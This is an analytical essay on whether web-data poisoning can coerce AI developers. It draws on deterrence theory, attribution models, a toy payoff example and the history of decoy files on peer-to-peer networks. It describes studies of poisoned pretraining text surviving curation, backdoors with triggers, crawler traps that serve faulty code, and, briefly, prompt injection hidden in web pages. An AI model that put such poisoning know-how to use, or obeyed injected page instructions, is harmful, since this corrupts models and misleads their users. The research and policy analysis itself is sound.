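# Can Data Sabotage Deter AI Developers, and What Does It Do to Shared Training Data?

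## What data sabotage is and what deterrence requires

Data sabotage is the deliberate spoiling of data that someone else may use to train an AI model. Its technical form, data poisoning, means placing examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves worse or differently. Saboteurs include website owners, anonymous campaigners, and artists who alter their pictures before posting them. Some want something from AI developers, such as a licence fee or compliance with notices barring automated visitors, while others just want AI models to be worse.

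A website owner who publishes programming advice can sabotage the data that AI developers collect from her site. Developers collect it with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and store their content. She can send the crawlers code that looks sound but contains errors, while human readers still get the correct code. Tools for this already exist. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes, and of two crawler traps, which feed a crawler an endless maze of generated pages. Even when some of her false code ends up inside a model, it deters developers only if they act differently as a result.

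The idea that people outside a technology company could bargain with bad data took shape in the framework proposed in *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021). Search engines and recommendation systems depend on what the public clicks, rates and posts, which gives the public some power over the companies that run them. Vincent and colleagues described three ways to use this power. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they contribute harmful data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer.

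Of the levers they compared, they rated poisoning as having the highest barriers and the most legal risk, since it involves deception and may break computer abuse laws. But a small group can do a lot of damage by poisoning data, whereas a small data strike has little effect because a system that already has plenty of data loses little when a few people leave. They also noted that if the company can detect and delete the bad data, poisoning achieves no more than a strike would.

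Their examples mostly concern users of a platform, such as a listener who plays music he dislikes to mislead a recommender. A website owner, by contrast, may never have used the developer's product, but the developer's crawler visits her site anyway. For her, a strike means blocking the crawler, which is much more popular than poisoning data. Zhang and colleagues report that by July 2025 more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. They also found 3,312 actions against AI in posts from 25 Reddit communities, of which only 4.6% involved data poisoning.

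### From web page to trained model

The owner's page passes through several stages, run by different organisations, before it becomes part of a finished model's training. The first is crawling. Large developers can run their own crawlers, but much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. All three are large public collections of text for training models. One visit from Common Crawl's crawler can therefore put the same page into several collections, and through them it can reach developers whose own crawlers never visited the site.

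Next, a program extracts the main text from each stored page and removes menus and other clutter. Curation then turns the raw pages into a corpus by filtering them and removing duplicates. The usual filters identify the language, apply rules about length, repetition and odd symbols, and remove near-copies. Some pipelines add a trained classifier that scores each document for quality. For code, the filters also check licences, syntax and structure. Zhang and colleagues point out that all this relies on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects the quality of its content. That assumption fails for fluent text with false content.

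The developer then pretrains a model on the corpus, which teaches it to predict text. The model next goes through instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples of requests and good answers, and often reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its output. Researchers have poisoned these later stages too, but a website owner is more likely to reach the model through the crawl, because developers usually select or commission the examples used later.

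Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned text is lost before it reaches the training data. They studied a saboteur who controls no websites and posts comments on other people's, and they simulated the attack on stored pages to avoid causing harm. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted. Each filter then removed more than half of what reached it: 28.8% of the remaining pages passed the rules on form, 40.4% of those passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier. Multiplying these rates implies that about 0.13% of attempts get through.

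Even that small fraction, applied across Common Crawl, would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. A website owner also has fewer steps to complete, because she controls her own page and doesn't need a comment section. If her pages were kept at the same rate as the comment pages, about one in 25 of those the crawler stored would reach the corpus.

Poisoned text that reaches the training corpus does not necessarily do damage. In a second experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison rate, the share of the training data that was poisoned, ranged from 0.001% to 0.1%. The pretrained models shifted towards the favoured company, and at the higher rates the shift was about as strong in large models as in small ones. Instruction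 tuning on clean examples then removed most of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while a model of 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. All of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so the exact figures are less informative than the trend, which is unfavourable to a saboteur because the larger model kept less of the shift.

### What the poison does

Poisoning can harm a model in different ways. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, distinguish attacks that degrade a model's performance or alter its predictions from an especially harmful kind called a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might normally write good code but produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears. If enough of the website owner's faulty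 code got into the training data, it would cause general degradation, a loss of quality across the model's ordinary work.

Both backdoors and general degradation have drawbacks for a saboteur who wants to bargain. A backdoor can go unnoticed for years, so the saboteur would have to announce or demonstrate it to put pressure on the developer. General degradation should show up in the developer's own tests, but the developer may not attribute it to sabotage, because models can perform poorly for many other reasons.

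Both differ from a more familiar failure, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering and repeats a false claim it finds there. Many chatbots search this way. The model hasn't been poisoned, because its training is unchanged, and the error can disappear once the page is removed or the search finds a better one. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page for an AI system to follow when it reads the page, also leaves training unchanged. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) surveys such instructions on the public web, drawing partly on Common Crawl, so prompt injections and poisoned training data can appear in the same archive. But if a chatbot repeats a planted falsehood an hour after it went online, that is evidence about search, not about whether the falsehood could survive curation and training.

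### Threats and promises

The standard vocabulary for changing someone's conduct by threats comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what the other side decides. Coercion works by influencing that decision, so the victim has to expect the harm and be able to avoid it by giving in. Schelling adds that the difference often lies in the intent rather than the instrument.

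The website owner's false code is a small act of brute force if she wants AI models to be worse, and it succeeds to the extent that it does damage. If she would gladly stop once crawlers respected her notice, the same code is an attempt at coercion, and it fails unless some developer changes course, however much damage it does.

Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment* divides coercion into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is persuading someone not to act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is using a threat to make someone stop or change what they are already doing. In his example, a driver who parks across the road to deter others can simply wait, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants to compel a parked car to move has to drive at it, fast enough that only the other person can prevent the crash.

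Developers are already collecting web pages, so a demand that they stop is closer to the second driver's problem. Schelling considered threats meant to make the other side break off something it is already doing, such as an overflight, a blockade or support for a rebellion, and concluded that they have some of the character of compellence. He thought compellence was more complicated than deterrence for several reasons. It needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. The coercer often has to begin the harm before anyone believes the threat, and then keep it up. Complying is embarrassing because it is conspicuous. A demand to "go back" is also less simple than a demand to "stop where you are", because it raises the question of how far. For example, a developer that agrees to leave a site alone in future may still have last year's copy and models trained on it.

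History gives his pessimism some support. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35% of the time. Those cases involve states threatening one another, often backed by armies, so the figure should not be applied to websites. But it does suggest that even actors with far more power to hurt than a website owner usually fail to compel their targets.

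She does have the advantage that she only has to set up the bad pages once, for any crawler that ignores her notice. The next move is then up to the crawler, as with the minefield in Schelling's account of deterrence. This has the form of deterrence, but its aim is still mostly compellence, because she wants the crawler's operator to stop doing something it already does.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter. Punishment threatens harm in return for an act, while denial makes the act fail or yield little. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* draws on Snyder's 1959 monograph to compare them. The loss from punishment is large, but the target finds it hard to calculate and has reason to doubt that it will come. The loss from denial is smaller, more certain and easier to calculate.

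Data sabotage can work by denial or by punishment. A scraper that collects a thousand worthless pages has been denied useful data. A developer whose finished model writes faulty code has been punished, and may have to pay for retraining. Snyder warned that the line between the two is not absolutely sharp, and here detection turns punishment into denial. When curation catches the poison, the developer loses only what the model would have learned from the genuine page. Vincent and colleagues likened this outcome to a strike, but the loss is very small when it comes from one site among millions.

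The analogy with nuclear strategy is imperfect because the two threats are doubtful for different reasons. Cold War threats were doubtful largely because the side that carried them out could expect to suffer in return. A website owner risks a lawsuit at worst, but her threat is doubtful because most of her poisoned data may never make it into the training data.

A threat also requires assurance, which means the target must believe that the harm will not come if it complies. Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. Biddle gives the general rule that a target that expects to suffer either way will not concede. A developer whose corpus is already full of data that others have poisoned is in much the same position, since complying with a new threat would not undo that harm.

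Assurance is unusually hard to give when the threat is poisoned data. Schelling described threats that the coercer cannot recall once they are in motion and that do not stop by themselves when the victim gives in. Poisoned pages can easily become such a threat. The owner can take her pages down the day a developer agrees to her terms, but the copies in a public archive remain, and the developer may collect them the following year.

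For a saboteur's threat to change what a developer does, then, six things have to be true:

1. The saboteur makes a clear demand. "Obey the notice on my site" tells a developer what to do. "Stop building AI" leaves it with nothing it could do and remain an AI developer.
2. She is able to hurt the developer. Her poison has to get through curation and later training in sufficient quantity, or else deprive the developer of something it cannot easily find elsewhere.
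3. The developer notices the harm and traces it to sabotage. If it blames a weak model on a bad training run, it has no reason to think about her at all.
4. The developer believes the threat. It must expect the poison to keep coming if it carries on, and expect its own filters to miss a good part of it.
5. The saboteur knows who complied. This is a problem of attribution, or working out who did something. A crawler can hide its identity, and a developer that never visited her site may have got her pages from an archive.
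6. She spares those who comply. That means aiming the poison narrowly enough to miss them, and being believed when she says she will. Even then her promise covers only her own pages, and a developer that makes peace with her has made peace with one website.

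## When a poisoning threat would change a developer's decision

Some simple arithmetic shows how these conditions depend on one another. Suppose a developer is deciding what to do about web pages whose owners object to AI training. It can take the pages anyway, or it can comply with what the owners ask, which may mean leaving the pages alone or paying for them. Four quantities affect the choice:

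- V is the developer's net gain from taking the contested data instead of complying.
- L is its loss if poison takes effect in its model.
- q1 is the chance of that loss if it takes the data.
- q0 is the chance of that loss if it complies.

V includes both what the data adds to the developer's model and the fees the developer avoids paying. *Market Design for AI* (2026), a theoretical study of how to pay creators for training data, notes that AI firms have so far scraped content largely without asking, paying or crediting its creators. It also notes that creators' works are correlated, so a creator who sells her own work in effect sells part of other people's. This correlation keeps V low for any one website, because a developer that leaves the site out can learn much of the same material from others. V can still be high for a policy of ignoring every such objection on the web.

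On average, taking the data is worth V − q1L to the developer, and complying is worth −q0L. A developer that cares only about these averages will comply only if

(q1 − q0)L > V.

So the total harm matters less than the part the developer can avoid by complying. The two chances are the developer's own estimates, so poison it has never heard of doesn't affect its decision.

### An invented example

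In an invented example with arbitrary units, V is 20, L is 100, and the chance of harm is 50% if the developer takes the data and 10% if it complies. Taking the data has an expected value of 20 − 50 = −30, while complying has an expected value of −10. The developer expects to lose less by complying, so the threat works.

The threat fails if the developer can screen its data at a cost of 5, using a filter that removes 90% of the poison and, we assume for simplicity, 90% of the risk. Taking the data and screening it then yields 20 − 5 − 5 = +10, while complying still yields −10, or −6 if the developer screens the rest of its data too. At the same cost, any filter that removes more than half of the poison would defeat the threat.

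In the final case, there is again no filter, but most of the poison reaches developers whether or not they comply, so complying leaves a 45% chance of harm. Complying now has an expected value of −45, while taking the data still has an expected value of −30. The developer therefore takes the data, although it expects a heavy loss. Because taking the data raises the chance of harm by only five percentage points, L would have to exceed 400 for the threat to work, compared with 50 in the first case.

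| Invented case | Take the data | Comply | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison mostly spares those who comply, no screening | −30 | −10 | Comply |
| Poison mostly spares those who comply, screening | +10 | −6 | Take |
| Poison hits almost everyone, no screening | −30 | −45 | Take |
| Poison hits almost everyone, screening | +10 | −9.5 | Take |

The last two rows show that indiscriminate poison is a poor threat because it removes the reason to comply. It also gives even the most considerate developer a strong reason to buy filters. Screening improves a compliant developer's result by only 4, from −10 to −6, when poison mostly spares those who comply, but by 35.5 when poison hits almost everyone. Once the developer has the filters, it has less to fear from an owner who targets her poison carefully, so saboteurs who poison everyone can weaken the position of owners who want to bargain.

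The filter in this example removes poison and leaves useful data alone. A filter that threw out nine-tenths of the data on the contested pages would shrink V as much as it shrank the risk, and the developer would have no more reason to take the data than before. The heavy losses that Graf and colleagues measured in ordinary curation don't defeat a threat by themselves, because those filters discard most genuine pages too.

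The example may also overstate how much the filter helps. If a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to do the damage, removing 90% of them may still leave enough behind, in which case the risk falls by much less than 90%.

Some evidence from international politics suggests that targets think about q0. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) gave 1,028 US citizens a scenario set in 2025 where China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. The researchers varied China's relative power and its record of restraint. Respondents were more willing to give in when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater power made China's threat more credible but its assurance less credible, while a record of restraint made the assurance more credible.

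These were members of the public judging an imaginary dispute between states, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of how a company would decide. But real governments have reasoned the same way. Cebul and colleagues cite Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister under Saddam Hussein, who complained that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it met the demands of UN weapons inspectors.

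### Knowing who took the data

To keep q0 low, data owners have to avoid poisoning the developers that comply, which is difficult if they can't tell who took their data. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, studied this problem with cyberattacks in mind. Their model has several potential attackers and one defender. Here, the potential attackers are developers that might scrape a site, and the defender is the site's owner. A developer attacks by taking her data against her wishes, and she retaliates with poison.

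In the first stage of the game, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. In the second, the defender sees a signal, such as an entry in her server's log, which points more or less reliably to one attacker, or to none. She then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if she retaliates against it. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party, though never enough to make up for the attack, and loses 1 if she retaliates against an innocent one. Each player knows its own possible gain but can only estimate the others'.

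The defender retaliates if y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent, given the signal. The attacker attacks if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. This is the same as the developer's rule above, where x is V/L and the rise in the chance of retaliation is q1 − q0. In the first invented case, x is 0.2 and the rise is 0.4, so the developer holds back.

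In the model, each developer's risk also depends on how the others behave. If one starts scraping more aggressively, the owner will suspect it more after any suspicious visit and suspect the others less. The others then face less retaliation for each visit, so they scrape more too. Baliga and colleagues describe them as hiding behind the aggressive one. Sometimes an attacker deliberately poses as another. According to American authorities, the Russian military agency GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, a mimic prefers to copy attackers that are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, so a scraper would do best to imitate a well-known crawler with a bad record.

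An owner can make three kinds of mistake. She can take a human reader for a crawler (a false alarm), miss a crawler that poses as a reader (a detection failure), or blame one developer for another's visit (a misidentification). In the model, whether better information helps her depends on which of these mistakes it corrects.

| Change in what the owner can tell | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| She has fewer false alarms | Helps |
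| She catches more visits, and always identifies the culprits in the new cases correctly | Helps |
| She catches more visits of every kind, and identifies culprits as well as before | Helps |
| She misses visits that she would otherwise have blamed on the wrong developer | Helps |
| She catches more visits whose culprits are especially hard to identify | Can backfire |
| She gets stronger proof in cases where she would already have retaliated | Can backfire |

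The last two results are surprising, and Baliga and colleagues give a numerical example of each. In one, a defender faces two attackers. The first attacks at 80% of its opportunities and the second at 50%. The defender then learns to detect attacks by the first that she used to miss, but these look like attacks by the second. She is no longer sure enough of who attacked to retaliate against the second, so it attacks more often. That makes her less sure when the first is responsible as well. In the end she never retaliates, and both attack at every opportunity.

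In the other example, a single attacker attacks a quarter of the time. The defender gets a warning after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. She then learns to recognise a piece of code that proves the attacker's guilt, but she finds it in only a quarter of attacks. A warning without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so she retaliates after only a third of such warnings, down from two-thirds. The attacker responds by attacking more often, a third of the time. A website owner could make the same mistake if she learned to identify some of a developer's visits by a technical fingerprint and became too lenient towards visits without it.

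A website owner can sometimes punish a crawler without knowing which company sent it, because her software can send false code to any visitor that has just ignored her notice. She only has to distinguish crawlers from readers and forbidden visits from permitted ones. An artist who alters a picture before posting it can't single out violators this way, since every visitor gets the same file.

The model also assumes that the defender minds hitting the innocent, but some saboteurs don't. If the defender retaliates equally often after every signal, including no sign of an attack, taking the data doesn't raise a developer's chance of facing retaliation. Under the attacker's rule, a developer with anything to gain will then take the data.

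### Knowing who spoiled it

A developer can also fail to recognize that poisoning has weakened its model. Iran made a similar mistake when Stuxnet, a computer worm, caused the centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear facility to malfunction for more than a year. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm. Stuxnet did damage, but it could hardly have persuaded Iran to change its policy while Iran was blaming other causes.

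When victims do suspect an attack, they can blame the wrong people. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A developer that finds deliberate errors in its data might likewise suspect a rival company or a foreign government before someone who runs a programming site.

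A developer can respond to an anonymous saboteur's demand if it knows what she wants and can tell that the poison came from her. The second condition is harder to meet, because people who had nothing to do with a bad model can also claim responsibility for it.

If developers or courts can identify saboteurs and punish them, some people will decide not to poison anything, especially if they face legal liability. Here the roles in the model are reversed, with saboteurs as the attackers and the developer as the defender. A notorious poisoning campaign then makes other saboteurs harder to identify, because a developer that finds bad data will suspect the campaign first. This helps a saboteur who only wants to do damage, but not one who wants a licence fee, because the developer may attribute her poison to people who want AI development to end and conclude that paying her would achieve nothing.

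### Proving that the threat is real

Anyone can put up a notice saying that a site's pages contain poison, so the notice alone is little evidence that they do. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two costly ways for leaders to make a threat more believable. Leaders can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer if they back down, typically through the disapproval of their own public. Or they can sink costs by spending on something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders who use either signal never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested these two signals and two others in experiments, and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high.

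An artists' association could commit itself by publicly promising its members that it would poison their work against any company that scraped it without a licence, because it would look weak if it then did nothing. An individual website owner has no such audience, and the software she installs costs too little to show much commitment. Such signals also show only that someone is willing to carry out a threat. A developer may readily believe that an angry website owner is willing, but it has more reason to doubt that her poison will survive curation and further training.

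To prove that, she has to reveal something about how the poison works, which can help the developer stop it. This is a well-known problem in cyber conflict, and Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain it in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* by contrasting cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. A state can display its missiles without making them much less dangerous, because the enemy can't reliably stop them all. But if it describes a cyberattack in enough detail to convince the target, the target can repair the weakness. If it gives no details, the threat sounds like a bluff. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

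In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret so the Soviets wouldn't make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses this case to explain why secret capabilities make poor deterrents. An adversary that doesn't know about a capability has no reason to fear it. If the adversary is told about it without proof, it may not believe the claim, and if it is given proof, it can develop a countermeasure.

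A saboteur who publishes a sample of her poison faces the same risk, because developers can use it to build a filter. If she demonstrates a backdoor in a finished model, she shows the developer which trigger to look for.

Suppose a website owner announces that her site sends false code to crawlers that ignore her notice. The developer's cheapest countermeasure may be to leave her site out of its training data. How much this matters to her depends on what she wants. If she wants to be left alone, she gets what she asked for and loses nothing by disclosing the threat. If she wants a licence fee, the developer has no reason to pay more than it would lose by excluding her site, which may be close to nothing. If she wants to damage AI models, she has told developers which pages to avoid.

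States sometimes find it worthwhile to reveal a secret capability. Green and Long recommend concealing one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, and see less harm in revealing one that has substitutes or that the adversary will be slow to counter. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, similarly finds that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a capability when they may be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond. By this standard, a saboteur with only one kind of poison should hide it, whereas a large group with many independent kinds could reveal one as proof.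 However, developers can respond faster than a slow bureaucracy, and a filter built for one kind of poison may also catch others.

A state can also show that a weapon works while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them misleading technical information. A saboteur could try to do the same by pointing to errors in a finished model without revealing the documents that caused them, but she would struggle to prove that her documents were responsible.

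Some researchers think unproven threats can deter. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who can signal that it is able to retaliate, but the attacker can't check this. In some equilibria the signals still deter. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that a general reputation for skill can discourage attackers and make them a little paranoid. They add that ransomware works even though the victim knows about the attack, because criminals charge less than it would cost to investigate or to reinstall the system. The same reasoning would help an owner who asked for a fee smaller than the cost of screening her pages. In the invented example, though, screening cost only 5, and a developer that has paid for a filter can use it on everyone's pages.

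### Groups that nobody leads

So far the saboteur has been one person or organisation that decides when to start and stop. But data sabotage can also come from thousands of people who use the same software and take orders from nobody. Such a group may do more harm than any single website, which raises q1. But it is much worse at making promises, because nobody can decide for all its members when to start and stop.

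First, no one can promise that the campaign will carry out its threat, because a manifesto commits only the person who wrote it. Everyone else can wait for others to do the work, particularly since one person's poison makes almost no difference. No one in particular loses face if the campaign dies out, either. This weakness may not matter much once the campaign is under way, because developers can judge the danger from the poison they find.

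Promising to stop the poisoning is harder, because a developer that wants to settle has nobody to negotiate with and no participant can call off the rest. The participants may also have different aims. If a developer starts honouring opt-out notices, it satisfies the people who wanted that, but those who want payment or an end to AI development carry on. Complying may also attract new demands, since a company that agrees to license some of its data may appear to admit that it needed permission for the rest.

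Assurance doesn't have to be perfect, however. If a leaderless group were responsible for the entire 50% risk in the invented example without screening, complying would have to reduce that risk by more than 20 percentage points to outweigh V. If the risk falls in proportion to the amount of poison, the threat works as long as the developer expects more than two-fifths of the poison to stop. The threat could therefore work even if many participants never stopped, but the developer would need some reason to expect the others to, and a group with no membership and no agreed demand would have difficulty providing one.

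A group's methods can also undermine its promise of restraint. Cebul and colleagues discuss what the political scientist Max Abrahms calls a credibility paradox in terrorism. Extreme violence makes a group's threat more believable but its promise of restraint less so, because governments infer extreme aims from extreme methods. Poisoning data is far less severe than terrorism, but developers may draw the same kind of inference. If software harms every model it can reach, they may conclude that the people behind it want to harm every model, even if some of those people would be satisfied with a licence.

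Cebul and colleagues think a powerful coercer can overcome such doubts by acquiring a reputation for restraint. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who followed his victories over Austria and France with treaties meant to reassure other powers that Germany wanted no more changes. Anonymous participants can't acquire such a reputation because they have no record that a developer could consult. The people who maintain a popular poisoning tool could partly make up for this by publishing one demand and setting the tool to spare crawlers that meet it, but they couldn't control people who changed the settings or kept using an old copy.

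### Threats that carry themselves out

A threat that software already carries out avoids many of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's promise. With the website owner's false code, the developer doesn't have to wonder whether she will act, and a thousand strangers who use the same settings don't have to coordinate. The assurance that developers who comply will be spared is also automatic, because a crawler that stays away from the forbidden pages never receives the false code.

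The imperfect-attribution model partly supports this reply. Baliga and colleagues found that if a defender can commit to a retaliation policy, every attacker attacks as often as before or less often. But the best policy can involve retaliating less after some signals. In one of their examples, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after both ambiguous and clear signs of an attack, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With commitment, she ignores the ambiguous signs and retaliates three-quarters of the time after clear ones, and the attacker attacks at only a quarter of its opportunities. For a website, the equivalent is software that responds only to plain violations, such as a visit to a page that the notice forbids.

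Automation can't make the poison harder to filter, and an automated threat deters only developers that know about it. Green and Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth in response to a nuclear attack. The machine fails to prevent an attack because the Soviets have not yet told anyone that it exists.

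The automatic assurance also depends on which crawlers the software poisons. If it poisons every crawler, permitted or not, the threat is fully reliable, but developers have no assurance that complying will spare them. Even carefully targeted software cannot spare a developer that respects the site owner's notice but gets her pages from a public archive.

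## Decoy files on file-sharing networks in the 2000s

The closest precedent for data sabotage is the record industry's campaign against peer-to-peer file sharing, in which people copy songs and films directly from one another's computers. US courts effectively shut down the first big service, Napster, in 2001. Napster kept its index on central servers, but KaZaA, the most popular service in 2004, spread its index over more than 20,000 of its users' machines, which made it much harder to shut down. The industry sued the companies behind the software and individual users, and it also sabotaged the networks, according to *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2005).

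The music industry hired specialist firms to spread decoy files. The Los Angeles Times' *The Piracy Arms Race* (2005) reports that one of them, Overpeer, used hundreds of computers to pose as more than four million users and released millions of fake files every hour. A competitor, MediaDefender, had 2,000 servers, and labels and studios paid it millions of dollars to slow the spread of new releases temporarily, according to Neowin's *Leaked Media Defender e-mails reveal secrets*. Overpeer's chief executive, Marc Morgenstern, said in The New York Sun's *Music Industry Foils Pirates By Seeding Networks With Fake Files* that the aim was to "increase the frustration and take away the fun quotient".

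In Snyder's terms, the decoys worked by denial, while the lawsuits threatened punishment. The decoy firms had some advantages that a website owner lacks. Their demand was clear, and a user who got a burst of noise instead of a song noticed immediately. They hardly needed to give assurance, because someone who bought the song from a shop never encountered a decoy. So if sabotage can deter people, it had a good chance of doing so here.

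### File pollution and index poisoning

In file pollution, the saboteur spoils the song itself. Liang, Kumar and colleagues found that a popular method was to insert tens of seconds of white noise into the middle of the song. Other saboteurs cut the song short, scrambled its data, or put its title on an older recording. Saboteurs then offered the spoiled file from many machines at once. Users who downloaded it into their shared folders without checking it passed it on to others.

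Index poisoning sabotages the search for a song instead, as Liang, Naoumov and Ross explain in *The Index Poisoning Attack in P2P File Sharing Systems*. The network identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The saboteur fills the index with entries that pair the song's title with random hashes matching no file. A user who picks one of these entries sees the message "more sources needed", tries another, and eventually gives up.

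Index poisoning takes much less bandwidth than pollution because the saboteur sends lines of text rather than whole songs. But a poisoned entry points to a file that doesn't exist, so users can't pass it on. Among the most common versions of each song on FastTrack, the network that KaZaA shared with a few other programs, a poisoned version typically had fewer than two copies, while a polluted one had around 70.

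Index poisoning could also harm people who weren't looking for a protected song. On Overnet, a network that eDonkey's users searched, saboteurs inserted machines that answered every query for a word in a protected title with invented hashes, so anyone searching for another title containing that word also got bad results. The Los Angeles Times reports that a similar attack on eDonkey in 2005, from an unknown source, disrupted searches for legal files. eDonkey's programmers found a way around the attack within days. Users who had switched to legal files could therefore still suffer from sabotage, at least briefly.

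### How much was fake

On 1 May 2004, Liang, Kumar and colleagues used a crawler to collect KaZaA's listings for seven recent hits. Each song had between 8,000 and 49,000 versions and between 174,000 and 1.8 million copies. Their software downloaded versions and counted a version as polluted if it wouldn't decode or if its length differed from the CD track's by more than 10%. By this test, the polluted share of copies ranged from 19.0% for Yellowcard's "Ocean Avenue" to 76.8% for D12's "My Band", and it exceeded half for four of the seven songs.

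These figures are slightly too low. The researchers listened to every version of two songs that had passed the test and found that 7% to 8% of these versions were also polluted. For three of the five older hits they checked, less than 2% of copies were polluted. Users also damage files by accident, but accidental damage would not be so much more common among new hits.

Even heavy pollution didn't always keep people from getting a song. Christin, Weigend and Chuang (*Content Availability, Pollution and Poisoning in File Sharing Peer-to-Peer Networks*, 2005) searched four networks for six songs, six films and three programs, using more than 50 computers in 18 countries. They chose items that saboteurs were not noticeably attacking, so they could measure normal results and then simulate attacks. In a separate test, they tried to download the 30 most-copied results for one song. On FastTrack,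 they had a good copy within 20 minutes despite the many damaged files, because the good versions tended to have more copies.

This defence could fail against a deliberate attack, depending on how the saboteur went about it. Christin and colleagues simulated three strategies:

- **Random decoys**, each different from the others, rank low in the results, so the saboteur needs enough of them to crowd out everything else. For an item with 100 genuine results, that means about 9,900 decoys, perhaps at every hub (a machine that holds part of the index).
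- **Replicated decoys** exploit the ranking. Some 30 to 40 decoys with about ten copies each, or 300 to 400 files per hub, are enough to push genuine files down the list. But a service that lists known fakes can defeat them.
- **Replicated transient decoys** change before such a list can catch up. The only defence that Christin and colleagues knew to be in use was for file sharers to misspell the title on purpose.

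These simulations concern what users would see, and Christin and colleagues left the question of how users would react for later research.

By 2005 saboteurs were combining pollution with index poisoning. Liang, Naoumov and Ross measured ten songs from the iTunes chart on FastTrack that April, and for eight of them the two kinds of decoy together made up 65% to 95% of the copies on offer. The researchers identified saboteurs by the large number of versions of a song they offered, since ordinary users offered only a few. Fewer than 7% of users supplied over 77% of the copies, from only 624 internet addresses. Blocking 53 small ranges of addresses, out of more than 62,000 in use, would have shut them out.

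### How users decided what to trust

KaZaA let users rate files from "excellent" to "delete file", but Liang, Kumar and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of copies had any rating. They also concluded that the decoy firms were giving their own files good ratings. Of the well-rated copies of "My Band", 52% were polluted. They called the system meaningless against such an onslaught, but their figures suggest that a good rating could sometimes be useful. Only 2% of the well-rated copies of Britney Spears's "Toxic" were polluted, compared with 52% of all copies of the song.

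Content hashes were more reliable. Once somebody had listened to a file and posted its hash, others could recognise exact copies without downloading them. But a hash can't show that the original was good, so users had to trust whoever posted it. They came to depend on websites where volunteers listed checked files, usually with a moderator to settle disputes, and these sites were easier to sue than millions of users. Liang, Naoumov and Ross report that a popular forum for eDonkey links shut down under legal attack, and that something similar happened to a large index of BitTorrent files.

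Credence, a program for the Gnutella network, was an attempt to restore trust without gatekeepers. Walsh and Sirer (2006), in *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, describe how its users voted on whether a file matched its description. The program gave more weight to people whose past votes agreed with the user's own, and some weight to people who agreed with them in turn. If someone consistently voted for decoys and against genuine files, the program counted their votes in reverse. A central authority issued the keys users signed their votes with, but it played no part in judging files.

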